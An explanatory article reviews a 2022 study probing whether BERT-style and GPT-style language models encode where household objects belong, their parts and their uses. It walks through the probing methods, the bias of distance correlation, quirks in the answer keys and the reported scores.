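# Do BERT-style language models know where objects belong, what their parts are and what they are used for?

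## What is being asked, and of which models?

BERT, short for Bidirectional Encoder Representations from Transformers, is a language model that researchers at Google published in 2018. A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to estimate which words are likely at a given point. People use BERT and the many models based on it to sort documents, find names in them and pick out the answers to questions. Although these models learn from text alone, one might expect a model that handles language well to have learned that fridges belong in kitchens.

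Henlein and Mehler (2022), in *What do Toothbrushes do in the Kitchen?*, tested how much BERT-style language models know about three everyday relations. The first links an object to the room it belongs in, such as a fridge to a kitchen. The second, which linguists call meronymy, links a part to its whole, such as a mattress to a bed. The third links an object to an action that involves it, such as a book to reading. We can call knowledge of all three object-relation knowledge.

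In each pair of words, Henlein and Mehler start from one, the source, and look for the other, the target. For example, "fridge" is a source and "kitchen" is its target. They assume that the association is stronger from source to target than in reverse. This makes sense for a fridge, which has few other places to be, while a kitchen holds dozens of other things.

### Static and contextualised vectors

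A language model has to turn words into numbers. The older method gives each word in the vocabulary one list of numbers, a vector, which stays the same whatever sentence the word appears in. The best-known sets of these static word vectors are word2vec, GloVe and fastText, and the versions in Henlein and Mehler's study have 300 numbers per word. One variant of word2vec learns its vectors by predicting a word from the words around it. Ethayarajh (2019) points out in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* that, in theory, both word2vec and GloVe amount to compressing a huge table of which words occur near which. Words that appear near similar words therefore get similar vectors. The vector for "fridge" is close to the one for "freezer", and probably not far from the one for "kitchen".

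The obvious drawback is that all senses of a word share one vector. This matters for household objects because some of the words for them and their parts have several senses. "Mouse" is among the office objects in Henlein and Mehler's test, and "spring" and "ring" are among the parts of a lock.

BERT computes a word's vector afresh for every sentence, so it has no such restriction. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) describes the steps. The model first splits the sentence into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, each a whole word or, for rarer words, a piece of one. Each token's starting vector is the sum of three vectors: one for the token itself, one for its position, and one for which of two stretches of text it comes from. At this stage, the token vector for "mouse" is still the same in every sentence, much as in word2vec.

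The sentence then passes through a stack of layers, 12 in BERT-Base and 24 in BERT-Large. In every layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates each token's vector with information from the other tokens, to its left and to its right. The layer computes a query, a key and a value vector from each token. The better one token's query matches another token's key, the more that other token's value contributes to the first token's new vector. After a few layers, the "mouse" that somebody clicked and the "mouse" that the cat caught have different vectors, which makes BERT a contextualised model.

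Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector changes with context, using words that appear in at least five different sentences. On average, a single fixed vector could account for less than 5% of the variation in a word's vectors across sentences. This held in every layer of BERT, GPT-2 and an older model, ELMo, after correcting for the fact that these models' vectors all point in roughly the same direction. Words still keep some of their identity in context, since the vectors for two occurrences of the same word are more alike than those for two different words.

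### Learning by filling gaps

BERT learns its weights by filling gaps in text. During training, a program picks 15% of the tokens at random, and the model predicts them from the rest of the text. The program replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a special mask token and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues mixed the three cases because the mask token never appears when people later adapt the model to a practical task.

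Suppose the text is "She put the milk back in the fridge" and the last word is hidden. BERT computes a vector $h$ for the gap and compares it with a stored vector $e_w$ for every word $w$ in its vocabulary:

$$p(w \mid \text{context}) = \frac{\exp(e_w \cdot h)}{\sum_{w'} \exp(e_{w'} \cdot h)}$$

The closer the match, the higher the probability, and the division makes all the probabilities add up to one. Training adjusts the model's parameters, 110 million in BERT-Base, to raise the logarithm of the probability of the original word. Nothing in this procedure is specific to rooms, parts or uses, but whatever improves the guesses tends to stay in the model, and some record of where people keep milk would improve this guess.

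Devlin and colleagues trained BERT on 800 million words of books and 2.5 billion words of English Wikipedia. They added a second training task, in which the model predicted whether one passage followed another in the original text.

A model that learns by filling gaps from both sides is a masked language model. Three relatives of BERT belong to this type, at least in part:

- Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019), in *RoBERTa*, kept BERT's design but dropped the second exercise and trained for longer on ten times as much text, 160GB against 16GB.
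- Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, made all layers share one set of parameters and slimmed down the vocabulary table, which cut the large version from 334 million parameters to 18 million.
- Clark, Luong and colleagues (2020), in *ELECTRA*, trained two networks together: a small masked language model, the generator, puts plausible wrong words into a text, and a larger network, the discriminator, learns to spot them.

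Henlein and Mehler tested ELECTRA's generator, because many of their tests need a model that can fill a gap. Clark and colleagues, who made ELECTRA, discard the generator after training and keep the discriminator, so Henlein and Mehler's ELECTRA scores are only weak evidence about the discriminator.

Unlike BERT, GPT-2 is a causal language model, which learns to predict the next word from all the words before it (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). Henlein and Mehler tested a version with about 774 million parameters, along with two larger models of the same type, GPT-Neo (2.7 billion) and GPT-J (6 billion). In "The fridge stands in the kitchen", BERT's vector for "fridge" can reflect the word "kitchen", but GPT-2's can't because "kitchen" comes later.

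Today's chatbots descend from the GPT line, and *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that "LLM" has mostly meant GPT-type models since ChatGPT appeared. BERT-type models, usually called encoders, are still used for narrower jobs, and *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) recommends them where the output is a label, a span of text or a retrieval score. The main modern successor to BERT is ModernBERT (2025), which reads up to 8,192 tokens at once, compared with BERT's 512. According to *MoganBert-TR* (2026), ModernBERT's architecture has become the de facto basis for single-language encoders, and a multilingual relative, mmBERT, covers more than 1,800 languages. *NeoMME* (2026) counts EuroBERT in the same generation.

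The original BERT, released in 2018, is also still in use. BERT-Base came fifth in Cloudsmith's early 2026 ranking, *Top 10 most popular LLM models on Hugging Face*, with 40.1 million downloads in a month from Hugging Face, the main public library of open models. *The ATOM Report* (2026) cautions that download counts overstate use, especially for small models, because automated systems fetch the same files repeatedly. Even if actual use is much lower than the count suggests, a lot of software evidently still runs BERT-Base.

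### Why the answer is not obvious

Henlein and Mehler use the sentence "After getting up, I ate an apple" to show what text leaves out. A reader easily infers that the narrator got out of a bed in a bedroom, went to the kitchen, took the apple and probably washed it in the sink, even though the words "bedroom", "kitchen" and "sink" don't appear in the sentence. Writers skip what their readers already know, a habit that researchers call reporting bias.

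This is a handicap for a model that learns by predicting hidden words. If "apple" is hidden, the model may learn something about what people eat. But it learns nothing about kitchens whichever word is hidden, because the sentence doesn't mention a kitchen that the model could predict or use as context.

Other sentences may make up for the lack of direct statements. Novelists sometimes send a character to the kitchen for an apple, and such mentions could add up over 3.3 billion words. Parts look harder to learn, because people rarely write that beds have mattresses. They write that someone hid money under the mattress or lay down on it. A model could plausibly learn a lot from such hints, or very little. If all the useful evidence lies in which words appear near each other, static vectors can draw on it too, and BERT's more complex architecture may add little.

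### Four things "encode" can mean

The answer also depends on what would count as having the knowledge. Henlein and Mehler ask how far it is "implicitly encoded" in the models, and that word covers at least four different claims. Take "wheel" and "car":

1. Association: the model ties the two words together. Their vectors are similar, or the mention of a wheel makes "car" more probable.
2. Completion: given "A wheel is part of a ...", the model puts "car" at or near the top of its list.
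3. Recoverability: a probing classifier can get the answer out of the vectors. This is a small separate model that learns from the vectors of other parts, with the right answers supplied, and then has to output "car" for the vector of "wheel".
4. Relation: the model represents that the wheel is part of the car, as distinct from the car being part of the wheel, or the wheel merely being something one finds near cars.

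Association is by far the easiest relation to find. The vector for "car" is close to the vector for "wheel", but it is also close to those for "driver", "garage" and "lorry", none of which is part of a car. The usual measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is the same whichever word comes first, so we can't tell from even a high score for "wheel" and "car" which is the part and which is the whole.

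A model that has learned only that wheels and cars turn up together would pass a test of association. It may well pass a completion test too, since "car" is a decent guess for a gap in almost any sentence with a wheel in it. Reversing the sentence would expose the problem. "Wheel" is the wrong way to complete "A car is part of a ...", but a model that relies on association alone would probably predict it.

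*A Primer in BERTology* (Rogers, Kovaleva and Rumshisky, 2020), a survey of more than 150 studies, reports experiments by Ettinger in which BERT's predictions did not change when she shuffled the word order or removed subjects and objects. This suggests that BERT may complete a sentence correctly without relying on the words "is part of".

The imaginary model could also do well when tested with a classifier. If the only possible answers are "car", "bed" and "door", the classifier only has to learn which region of the vector space goes with vehicles. The premise of the method, as Ethayarajh puts it, is that if a simple model can learn to predict a property from the vectors, then the vectors already contained it. That is a fair inference about what the vectors contain, but it doesn't show whether the language model uses that information. Rogers and colleagues repeat a warning to that effect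 and add that a failed probe does not prove the information is missing.

A model might represent the relation properly and still do badly on an awkwardly worded template, so the four senses are not strictly ordered. But success on association is weak evidence that a model represents the relation, and most of the easy tests measure association.

Henlein and Mehler saw this difficulty and ran a small check on BERT-Large, hiding the relation instead of the object. The model did very well at supplying "in" between objects and rooms, but its dominant answer between parts and wholes was "used by". They chose the candidate relations by hand and offer the result only as an illustration, but it is what one would expect from a model that links "mattress" to "bed" without representing that a mattress is part of a bed.

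## How is object knowledge read out of a model?

A language model has vectors for words and probabilities for the words that could fill a gap, and researchers have to turn these into a number for how strongly the model ties "fridge" to "kitchen". Henlein and Mehler compared the object's vector with the room's, measured how much naming one word raises the probability of the other, and trained small classifiers to pick the room from the object's vector. They scored all three methods against the same answer key, using a statistic that is above zero even for a model that guesses at random.

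### Comparing vectors

The simplest method comes from research on prejudice. *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan, 2017) introduced the word-embedding association test to find out whether static word vectors contain the same biases as people. It is based on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time people as they sort words. People are much quicker at labelling flowers pleasant and insects unpleasant than the other way round.

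The association test replaces reaction times with the cosine measure:

$$\cos(w,a) = \frac{w \cdot a}{|w|\,|a|}$$

This is 1 if two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. If $A$ is a set of pleasant words and $B$ a set of unpleasant ones, the association of a word $w$ is

$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} \cos(w,a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} \cos(w,b)$$

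A positive value means $w$ is closer to the pleasant words. The test adds up these values for the flowers and subtracts the total for the insects. It then checks how often a random split of the same words into two groups would give as large a difference. The 2016 draft of the paper reports an effect size of 1.50 for flowers and insects, where the maximum is 2.0.

The draft also contains a variant that comes closer to testing factual knowledge. For 50 occupations, it compares how strongly the word is associated with women rather than men to the percentage of women in that job in US labour statistics. The correlation was 0.90. The vectors came from web text, so ordinary writing contained usable information about who does these jobs. Henlein and Mehler looked for the same kind of information about rooms, parts and actions.

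They reduced the test to an average cosine:

$$\text{association}(S,T) = \operatorname*{mean}_{u \in S,\; v \in T} \cos(u,v)$$

Here $S$ contains the vectors for the source, such as "toaster", and $T$ contains those for the target, such as "kitchen". A static model has one vector for each, so the formula reduces to a single cosine.

The reduced version drops two safeguards. Caliskan and her colleagues used groups of words because many words have several meanings, which makes comparing single pairs noisy. They also subtracted one association from another, so that a word with high cosines to everything would not score higher for that reason. In the reduced version, such a word looks associated with every room. Of the scores that Henlein and Mehler compared with word frequency, the cosine scores seemed to depend on it most, though few of the correlations were statistically significant.

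### Getting one vector out of BERT

BERT's vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, so the experimenter has to put "toaster" into a sentence, preferably one that adds no meaning. In *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders*, May, Wang and colleagues (2019) put each word into near-empty templates such as "This is a {x}." Henlein and Mehler used six such templates for nouns, including "There is a {x}" and "A {x} is here", and six others for actions, such as "I {x} something". Each word therefore has six vectors, and comparing a source word with a target word means averaging the cosines of all 36 pairs.

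BERT also splits some words into pieces, and many household objects have names of several words, so one name can produce several vectors. May and colleagues avoided this problem by using the vector of a special marker that BERT puts at the start of every input, which often serves as a summary of the whole sentence. Henlein and Mehler instead took the largest number in each position across the pieces' vectors. If the two pieces of "frying pan" had the vectors (0.2, −0.5, 0.9) and (0.4, −0.1, 0.3), the result would be (0.4, −0.1, 0.9). This method worked slightly better for BERT and also works for the GPT models, which have no start marker. For static models, Henlein and Mehler averaged the vectors of the separate words unless the model had a vector for the whole name.

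A near-empty template such as "This is a mouse" gives BERT no context for telling the computer mouse from the animal. As an alternative, *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement* (2022) describes averaging a word's vectors over all the real sentences that contain it in a collection, but warns that the averaging may distort the associations in the original vectors.

May and colleagues had doubts about the cosine. They tested whether BERT links men with mathematics and women with the arts, and ran another test with science in place of mathematics. The first test gave a p-value of 0.00001 and the second 0.14, though one would expect similar results. They suggest that the templates may be less neutral than they look, or that the cosine is a poor measure of similarity for such models. They also stress that such a test can detect an association but can't rule one out. A low cosine between BERT's vectors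 for "toaster" and "kitchen" is therefore weak evidence that BERT lacks the knowledge that toasters belong in kitchens.

### Measuring a change in probability

BERT was trained to fill gaps in sentences, so one can also look at which words it predicts for them. Raw probabilities can mislead because some words are likely in almost any gap. In *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019) instead measured how much a word's probability rises when the sentence names something relevant. To test whether BERT associates programmers with men, they compared the probability of "he" in the first gap of "___ is a programmer" and "___ is a ___".

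Henlein and Mehler's template for rooms was "A/An {object} is usually in the {room}". To score "toaster" and "kitchen", one proceeds as follows:

1. Hide the room, as in "A toaster is usually in the ___", and note the probability of "kitchen".
2. Hide the toaster too, as in "A ___ is usually in the ___", and note the probability of "kitchen" again.
3. Divide the first probability by the second and take the logarithm.

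$$\text{score} = \log \frac{P(\text{target} \mid \text{source named})}{P(\text{target} \mid \text{source masked})}$$

Kurita and colleagues call the result the increased log probability. Here is how it works with invented numbers:

| Word in the gap | Toaster masked | Toaster named | Score (natural log) |
|---|---|---|---|
| kitchen | 0.02 | 0.20 | ln 10 = 2.3 |
| house | 0.30 | 0.30 | ln 1 = 0 |
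| bathroom | 0.04 | 0.01 | ln 0.25 = −1.4 |
| scullery | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | ln 10 = 2.3 |

"House" is the most probable word in both sentences, but naming the toaster doesn't change its probability, so it scores zero. "Scullery" scores as high as "kitchen" even though the model would almost never produce it. The score therefore measures association, and a model can do well on it without ever ranking the right room first.

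Henlein and Mehler also computed the score in the other direction, hiding the object and naming the room. If all of a model's probabilities fitted together consistently, the direction would make no difference. By the rules of probability, both scores would equal

$$\log \frac{P(\text{source}, \text{target})}{P(\text{source})\,P(\text{target})}$$

which is the same whichever word comes first. A fridge may well make "kitchen" more probable than a kitchen makes "fridge", but dividing by the baseline removes that asymmetry. BERT's training does not force its guesses for different gaps to be consistent, so in practice the two scores differ. The difference is then a quirk of how BERT fills each gap, and not evidence that the association itself is stronger in one direction.

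Kurita and colleagues compared their probability test with the cosine test on five associations in BERT. The cosine test found no significant association at the 1% level, while theirs found all five. But the two tests used different words. Many of the original words made the templates ungrammatical, so Kurita and colleagues replaced them with a few common ones, such as "flower" and "he", for the probability test. For race and pleasantness, the cosine test gave the larger effect size, 1.00 against 0.89, but did not reach significance. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the choice of words and the set-up of the significance test.

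#### Names of several words

A one-token gap can't hold a longer name such as "living room", so Henlein and Mehler scored only the first token of a target's name ("living" for "living room") and only the last token of a source's name ("curtain" for "shower curtain"). They also tried several gaps in a row, one for each part of the name, but the results were no better.

This affects only the word that the model has to guess, because the named word appears in full. It probably does little harm for rooms, since few other things that start with "living" would fit the gap. But "curtain" alone is only weakly associated with bathrooms. The problem is worse for the parts of a fridge, which include a refrigerator compartment, a freezer compartment, a butter compartment and a dairy compartment. When the model has to guess the part, all four get the probability of "compartment", so it cannot rank them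 differently.

#### Models that only read forwards

With causal models such as GPT-2, the missing word has to come at the end of the sentence. Henlein and Mehler gave the GPT models unfinished sentences such as "A toaster is usually in the" and measured the probability that "kitchen" comes next. Because these models have no mask token to replace "toaster" with, Henlein and Mehler used a neutral sentence, "This is usually in the", as the baseline.

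To go from room to object, they reversed the sentence to "In the kitchen is usually a". They had no convenient sentence that ends with the action, so they tested actions only from action to object, as in "I usually wear this". They report the plain probabilities for the GPT models as well as the log scores.

Static models such as word2vec and GloVe don't assign probabilities to the words that could fill a gap, so methods that rely on these probabilities don't work for them. Only the vector comparisons and the classifiers allow a direct comparison between static and contextualised models.

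### Training a classifier

The remaining method requires some correct answers in advance. Henlein and Mehler averaged each object's six template vectors and trained a program to predict the room from the result. They used three types of probing classifier:

- A nearest-neighbour classifier looks up the five training objects whose vectors are closest to the new one and takes the most common room among them. If three of the five nearest to "frying pan" are kitchen objects, the answer is "kitchen".
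- A linear support vector machine looks for a flat boundary between two groups of vectors, with as wide a margin on both sides as possible. To choose among five rooms, it combines several such boundaries.
- A feed-forward network multiplies the vector by learned weights to get 100 intermediate numbers, sets the negative ones to zero, and combines the rest into a score for each room. Setting negative numbers to zero allows the boundaries between rooms to bend.

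The room test had only 50 objects, ten for each of five rooms. BERT-Base's vectors have 768 numbers, so the classifier has about 77,000 adjustable weights and could memorise the answers. Henlein and Mehler therefore used leave-one-out testing. They trained the classifier on 49 objects, had it predict the room of the fiftieth, and repeated this until each object had been left out once.

The whole procedure was run 100 times, and each answer's score is the share of runs that produced it. If the network put the frying pan in the kitchen in 90 runs and in the living room in 10, the kitchen would score 0.9 and the living room 0.1. The network starts from random weights, so its answers can change between runs. The nearest-neighbour classifier has no such random element and should give the same answer every time.

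A classifier is given 49 correct answers before it makes a prediction, while the cosine and probability methods are given none, so part of its success may be due to the classifier rather than the language model. The classifier also never uses the model's vector for "kitchen". The rooms are only labels, and it would work just as well if they were numbered from one to five. A good result therefore shows that the vectors of kitchen objects have something in common, but not that the model connects them with the word "kitchen".

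### Scoring with distance correlation

Each method gives every object a score for each room, and Henlein and Mehler compared each room's scores with an answer key. The answer key for rooms comes from labelled video of real interiors. In it, "pillow" has a value of 0.56 for the bedroom, which is the estimated probability that someone who sees a pillow is in a bedroom.

To measure the agreement between the two lists, they used distance correlation, which Székely, Rizzo and Bakirov introduced in 2007. It measures how strongly objects that are far apart in one list tend to be far apart in the other. The more familiar Pearson correlation only captures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, so it can be zero when they are strongly related in some other way. The true distance correlation is zero only if the two quantities are independent.

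Take three objects: a stove, a bed and a bathtub. Suppose the answer key for "kitchen" is 1, 0, 0, and a model's invented scores are 3, 2, 1. The first step is to write down the distances between the objects within each list:

$$a = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad b = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 & 2 \\ 1 & 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

Next, subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column from each entry, and add the mean of the whole table:

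$$A = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -8 & 4 & 4 \\ 4 & -2 & -2 \\ 4 & -2 & -2 \end{pmatrix} \qquad B = \frac{1}{9}\begin{pmatrix} -10 & 2 & 8 \\ 2 & -4 & 2 \\ 8 & 2 & -10 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now multiply the matching entries of $A$ and $B$ and average the nine products. This gives 20/81, the squared distance covariance. Doing the same with $A$ and itself gives 16/81, and with $B$ and itself 40/81. The distance correlation is

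$$\sqrt{\frac{20/81}{\sqrt{(16/81)(40/81)}}} \approx 0.89$$

For static models, Henlein and Mehler also tried distance correlation in place of the cosine, treating the 300 numbers for "fridge" and the 300 for "kitchen" as the two lists.

### Why a low score may mean nothing

The model in this example ranked the stove first, as it should. The same three scores in a different order give the following results:

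| Rank of the stove | Pearson correlation | Distance correlation |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| Second | 0 | 0.56 |
| Last | −0.87 | 0.89 |

Distance correlation cannot be negative, so in principle a model that ranks everything backwards could get a good score. A model that ranks the stove as the least likely of the three to be in a kitchen does as well as one that ranks it correctly, because the distances are the same.

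The table also shows a bias in distance correlation. A model that assigned the scores at random would be equally likely to end up in each row, so its Pearson correlation would average zero, but its distance correlation would average 0.78.

Cope (2009), in *Discussion of: Brownian distance covariance*, traces this bias to the diagonals of the distance tables. Every object is at distance zero from itself in both lists, so the two tables share a pattern even when the lists are unrelated. The diagonal matters less as the lists get longer. Székely and Rizzo (2009), in *Rejoinder: Brownian distance covariance*, give the expected squared distance covariance for $n$ unrelated pairs:

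$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\mu_1\mu_2$$

where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average distances between two random values in each list. The fraction in front is 0.22 for three pairs, 0.020 for 50 and 0.010 for 100.

Distance correlation is noticeably biased upward even with 100 pairs. In *Improved distance correlation estimation*, Monroy-Castillo, Jácome and Cao (2024) simulated unrelated data 1,000 times in each of three set-ups. The average distance correlation was between 0.15 and 0.17, although the true value was zero. Henlein and Mehler's room test had only 50 objects. GPT-Neo's score of 0.36 for the bathroom is not significant at the 1% level, so a score of 0.2 or 0.3 for a single room may not reflect any real association.

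Székely and Rizzo also offer a correction, which subtracts the product of the two lists' average distances, divided by $n-1$, from the squared distance covariance. In the example, the amount subtracted is 16/81. The three rows of the table have squared covariances of 20/81, 8/81 and 20/81, so the subtraction leaves 4/81, −8/81 and 4/81, which average zero. A further factor rescales the result. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026), a paper on language models, sets out a corrected version for the same reason.

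Henlein and Mehler almost certainly used the uncorrected version. They cite the 2007 definition, mention no correction and report no negative scores, while Monroy-Castillo and colleagues found that about 60% of corrected values for unrelated data are negative. A drawback of the correction is that corrected values vary much more in small samples, according to *Notes on the interpretation of dependence measures* (2020).

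A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling one of the lists many times and checking how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. As Cope points out, the shuffled scores have the same bias, so the comparison is fair. For single rooms, whether Henlein and Mehler mark a score as significant is therefore more informative than the score itself.

They also join the lists for all targets into one and report a pooled score. With five rooms and 50 objects this gives 250 pairs, and the bias is much smaller. But every object appears five times, so the pairs are not independent. The pooled score also penalises a method whose scores are generally higher for one room than for another, even if it ranks the objects correctly within each room.

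Distance correlation also favours classifiers. Suppose that exactly ten of the 50 objects belong in the kitchen, and the cosine measure ranks those ten highest, with all 50 scores evenly spaced. The ranking is perfect, but its distance correlation with the answer key is only about 0.71, because the key contains only ones and zeros while the scores are spread evenly. Random orderings of the same scores would average less than 0.18. A classifier that labels every object correctly outputs ones and zeros, so it scores 1. Some of the gap between the two methods' results may therefore come from the form of their output rather than from how much knowledge each method finds.

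## What did the joint test of rooms, parts and actions find?

Using a trained classifier, Henlein and Mehler recovered a good deal of information about rooms and actions from most of the models they tested, but rather less about parts. BERT did best on rooms and actions. On parts, GloVe's static vectors beat all eight contextualised models. Several oddities in the answer keys explain some of this pattern.

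### The answer keys

For rooms, Henlein and Mehler used NYU Depth V2, a video collection with 464 labelled scenes. They liked it because its 895 object names are mostly everyday words, while another collection has labels such as "slot machine with chair". From the labels they estimated $P(\text{room} \mid \text{object})$, the probability of the room given the object, for the 50 objects in the test:

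| Room | Object with the highest value | Object with the lowest value | Average of the ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | toilet, 1.00 | faucet handle, 0.82 | 0.97 |
| Bedroom | dresser, 1.00 | pillow, 0.56 | 0.84 |
| Kitchen | frying pan, 1.00 | dishwasher, 0.97 | 1.00 |
| Living room | coffee table, 0.94 | remote control, 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Office | whiteboard, 1.00 | column, 0.81 | 0.88 |

The lists include a squeeze tube and a towel rod but no chair, table or sink, although Henlein and Mehler describe the listed objects as the most frequently mentioned. They also wanted to leave out objects found in every room, such as windows, so they probably favoured objects typical of one room. That makes the test easier and means the test can't show whether a model knows that a chair could be in almost any room.

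The values also depend on how many rooms of each type the videos show. With twice as many bedrooms, "television" would look more like a bedroom object.

The room data probably come from NYU Depth V2, which the main text names as the source. The caption of the object table instead names ScanNet, a different collection of scanned rooms, but Henlein's dissertation, *Toward Context-based Text-to-3D Scene Generation* (2022), describes the same calculation and also names NYU Depth V2.

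The parts come from an online picture dictionary, the *Online-Bildwörterbuch*. Henlein and Mehler picked six objects by hand: a bed, a dishwasher, a door, a mortise lock (a lock set into the edge of a door), a refrigerator and a toilet. Together they have 93 parts, from 10 for the bed to 20 for the toilet. Each part appears under only one object in the data, so its value for that object is 1.00.

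This produces some strange labels. "Leg" counts as a part of the bed only, and "shelf" as a part of the refrigerator only. A good model would link "leg" more strongly to people, tables and chairs than to beds. But the score for "bed" compares all the parts with one another, so "leg" should be as close to "bed" as "mattress" is. "Leg" is less of a problem for a classifier, since the bed is the only one of the six objects that obviously has legs. Other parts fit more than one of the six objects. The answer key assigns "motor" only to the dishwasher and "switch" only to the refrigerator, although both machines have both. It assigns "spring" only to the lock, although a bed's mattress can have springs too.

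For actions, Henlein and Mehler used HowToKB, a database of tasks extracted from the how-to website WikiHow, which they rebuilt from a fresh copy of the site. The six actions are "eat", "listen to", "play", "read", "wash with" and "wear", and the published lists give ten objects for each. The automatic extraction let through some odd objects, including "plenty" for "eat", "body language" for "read", and "side" and "perspective" for "listen to".

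The values for actions seem to measure something different from those for rooms. "Book" has only 0.08 for "read", which looks like the share of books among all the things people are told to read on WikiHow, or $P(\text{object} \mid \text{action})$. The probability that someone using a book is reading it should be much higher. If so, words such as "food" and "water" get high values partly because they are common.

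### The pooled scores

Henlein and Mehler tested 13 models. Eight are contextualised: BERT-Base, BERT-Large, RoBERTa, ELECTRA's generator, ALBERT, GPT-2, GPT-Neo and GPT-J. The other five are static, with one fixed vector per word: word2vec, GloVe, fastText, static-BERT and one they call Levy. Static-BERT's vectors are derived from BERT, and Levy is trained on grammatical links between words instead of on which words are nearby.

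The table gives the pooled distance correlations for four of the models. In each cell, the first number is for the cosine measure and the second for the neural classifier.

| Model | Rooms | Parts | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 0.43 / 0.78 | 0.20 / 0.49 | 0.53 / 0.71 |
| GPT-J | 0.23 / 0.74 | 0.16 / 0.62 | 0.23 / 0.69 |
| GloVe | 0.27 / 0.67 | 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.59 / 0.65 |
| fastText | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.28 / 0.61 | 0.51 / 0.68 |

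The choice of method matters more than the choice of model. On rooms, the four models' classifier scores are within 0.11 of each other, but each model scores at least 0.35 higher with the classifier than with the cosine. The cosine does especially badly with the GPT models. In Henlein and Mehler's preprint, GPT-2's cosine results are significant at the 1% level for only one room, the bathroom. GPT-Neo's pooled cosine scores, 0.15 for rooms and 0.12 for parts, don't reach that level.

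According to the paper, the neural classifier did best "in all cases". The tables contain at least three exceptions:

- For BERT-Large on actions, the linear classifier scored 0.73 and the neural one 0.68. This 0.73 is also the highest pooled score for actions in the whole study.
- For static-BERT on parts, the linear classifier was slightly ahead, with 0.54 against 0.52.
- For GloVe on actions, a measure that needs no training at all, the distance correlation between the two words' vectors, scored 0.68 against the neural classifier's 0.65.

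The neural classifier still won most of the comparisons, but the exceptions affect another of Henlein and Mehler's conclusions. They see a weak trend for BERT-Base to be the best contextualised model, and suggest that knowledge is harder to get out of BERT-Large because of its size. With the neural classifier, BERT-Base ties with BERT-Large on rooms and is 0.03 ahead on both parts and actions. With the linear classifier, BERT-Large is ahead on parts (0.46 against 0.45) and actions (0.73 against 0.69), and only 0.01 behind on rooms. These differences are tiny and based on a few dozen words, so they don't support an explanation based on size.

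The scores of 0.78 and 0.49 are also hard to judge in absolute terms, because there are no human scores to compare them with. People would make mistakes too if they had to assign "motor", "pump" or "switch" to one of the six objects.

### Rooms

With the neural classifier, all 13 models scored highest on the bathroom. BERT-Base and GloVe both scored 0.93 there, and GPT-J scored 0.92. Seven models, including GPT-J (0.63), scored lowest on the living room, while BERT-Base scored lowest on the office (0.61) and GloVe on the bedroom (0.45).

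Henlein and Mehler suggest that bathroom objects serve specific bathroom activities, while things that used to be in the living room, such as the television, have spread to other rooms. The answer key supports this, since it gives "television" only 0.53 for the living room. But it also makes the scores for the two rooms not directly comparable. A classifier that always puts the television in the living room gives it a score of 1, which is a poor match for 0.53 even though the living room is the best single answer. Similar names also make bathroom objects easier to place. The list includes "toothbrush", "toothbrush holder" and "toothpaste", and a classifier trained on two of them will easily place the third.

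The most interesting result on rooms required no classifier. GPT-J, given unfinished sentences such as "A toaster is usually in the", reached a pooled score of 0.56 with its plain probabilities for the next word. For single rooms, this was sometimes as good as training a classifier:

| Room | GPT-J, unfinished sentence | GPT-J, neural classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bathroom | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Bedroom | 0.62 | 0.64 |
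| Kitchen | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Living room | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Office | 0.49 | 0.69 |

Henlein and Mehler conclude that without training a classifier, the knowledge is mostly out of reach. For GPT-J and rooms, that seems too pessimistic.

BERT-Large scored only 0.36 when it had to fill in the room, but this comparison is unfair because 0.36 is a log score. GPT-J's log score was 0.41. Plain probabilities suit this test better because the answer key is itself a probability of the room given the object. Henlein and Mehler report no plain probabilities for BERT, so most of the apparent gap between the two models may come from the scoring method.

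*Leveraging Large (Visual) Language Models for Robot 3D Scene Understanding* (2022) reports similar success in naming a room from up to three of the objects in it, also using GPT-J without further training. *Extracting Zero-shot Common Sense from Large Language Models* (2022), an earlier paper on the method, reports very high accuracy for bathrooms, bedrooms, kitchens and living rooms. Accuracy for living rooms is presumably higher here because a sofa, a television and a coffee table together identify the room more clearly than any one of them does.

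Newer models also associate objects with the right rooms. In *Evaluating Language Models as Spatial Priors for Object-Goal Navigation*, Miura (2026) had two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it, generate furnished rooms. The frequency of each kind of object varied with the type of room, much as it does in real rooms, but the objects' distance from the walls did not.

### Parts

On parts, the neural classifier scored 0.65 with GloVe, 0.62 with GPT-J and 0.61 with fastText. With the five masked language models, it scored between 0.43 and 0.49. Static vectors outperformed BERT more clearly here than anywhere else in the study.

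Scores differed more between objects than between models. For the bed, the neural classifier scored 0.79 with BERT-Base, 0.84 with GloVe and 0.88 with GPT-Neo. For the dishwasher, it never scored above 0.36, and it scored 0.18 with BERT-Large. The parts of a bed include a mattress, a pillow and a headboard, which have little to do with anything else on the list. Many machines have the same parts as a dishwasher, such as a pump, a motor, a gasket and hoses.

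Henlein and Mehler attribute the low scores to technical vocabulary and give the dishwasher and the mortise lock as examples. That works for the dishwasher, but the lock was only difficult for some models:

| Model | Mortise lock, neural classifier |
|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.68 |
| fastText | 0.68 |
| GPT-J | 0.66 |
| GPT-2 | 0.65 |
| static-BERT | 0.47 |
| ELECTRA's generator | 0.39 |
| BERT-Base | 0.28 |
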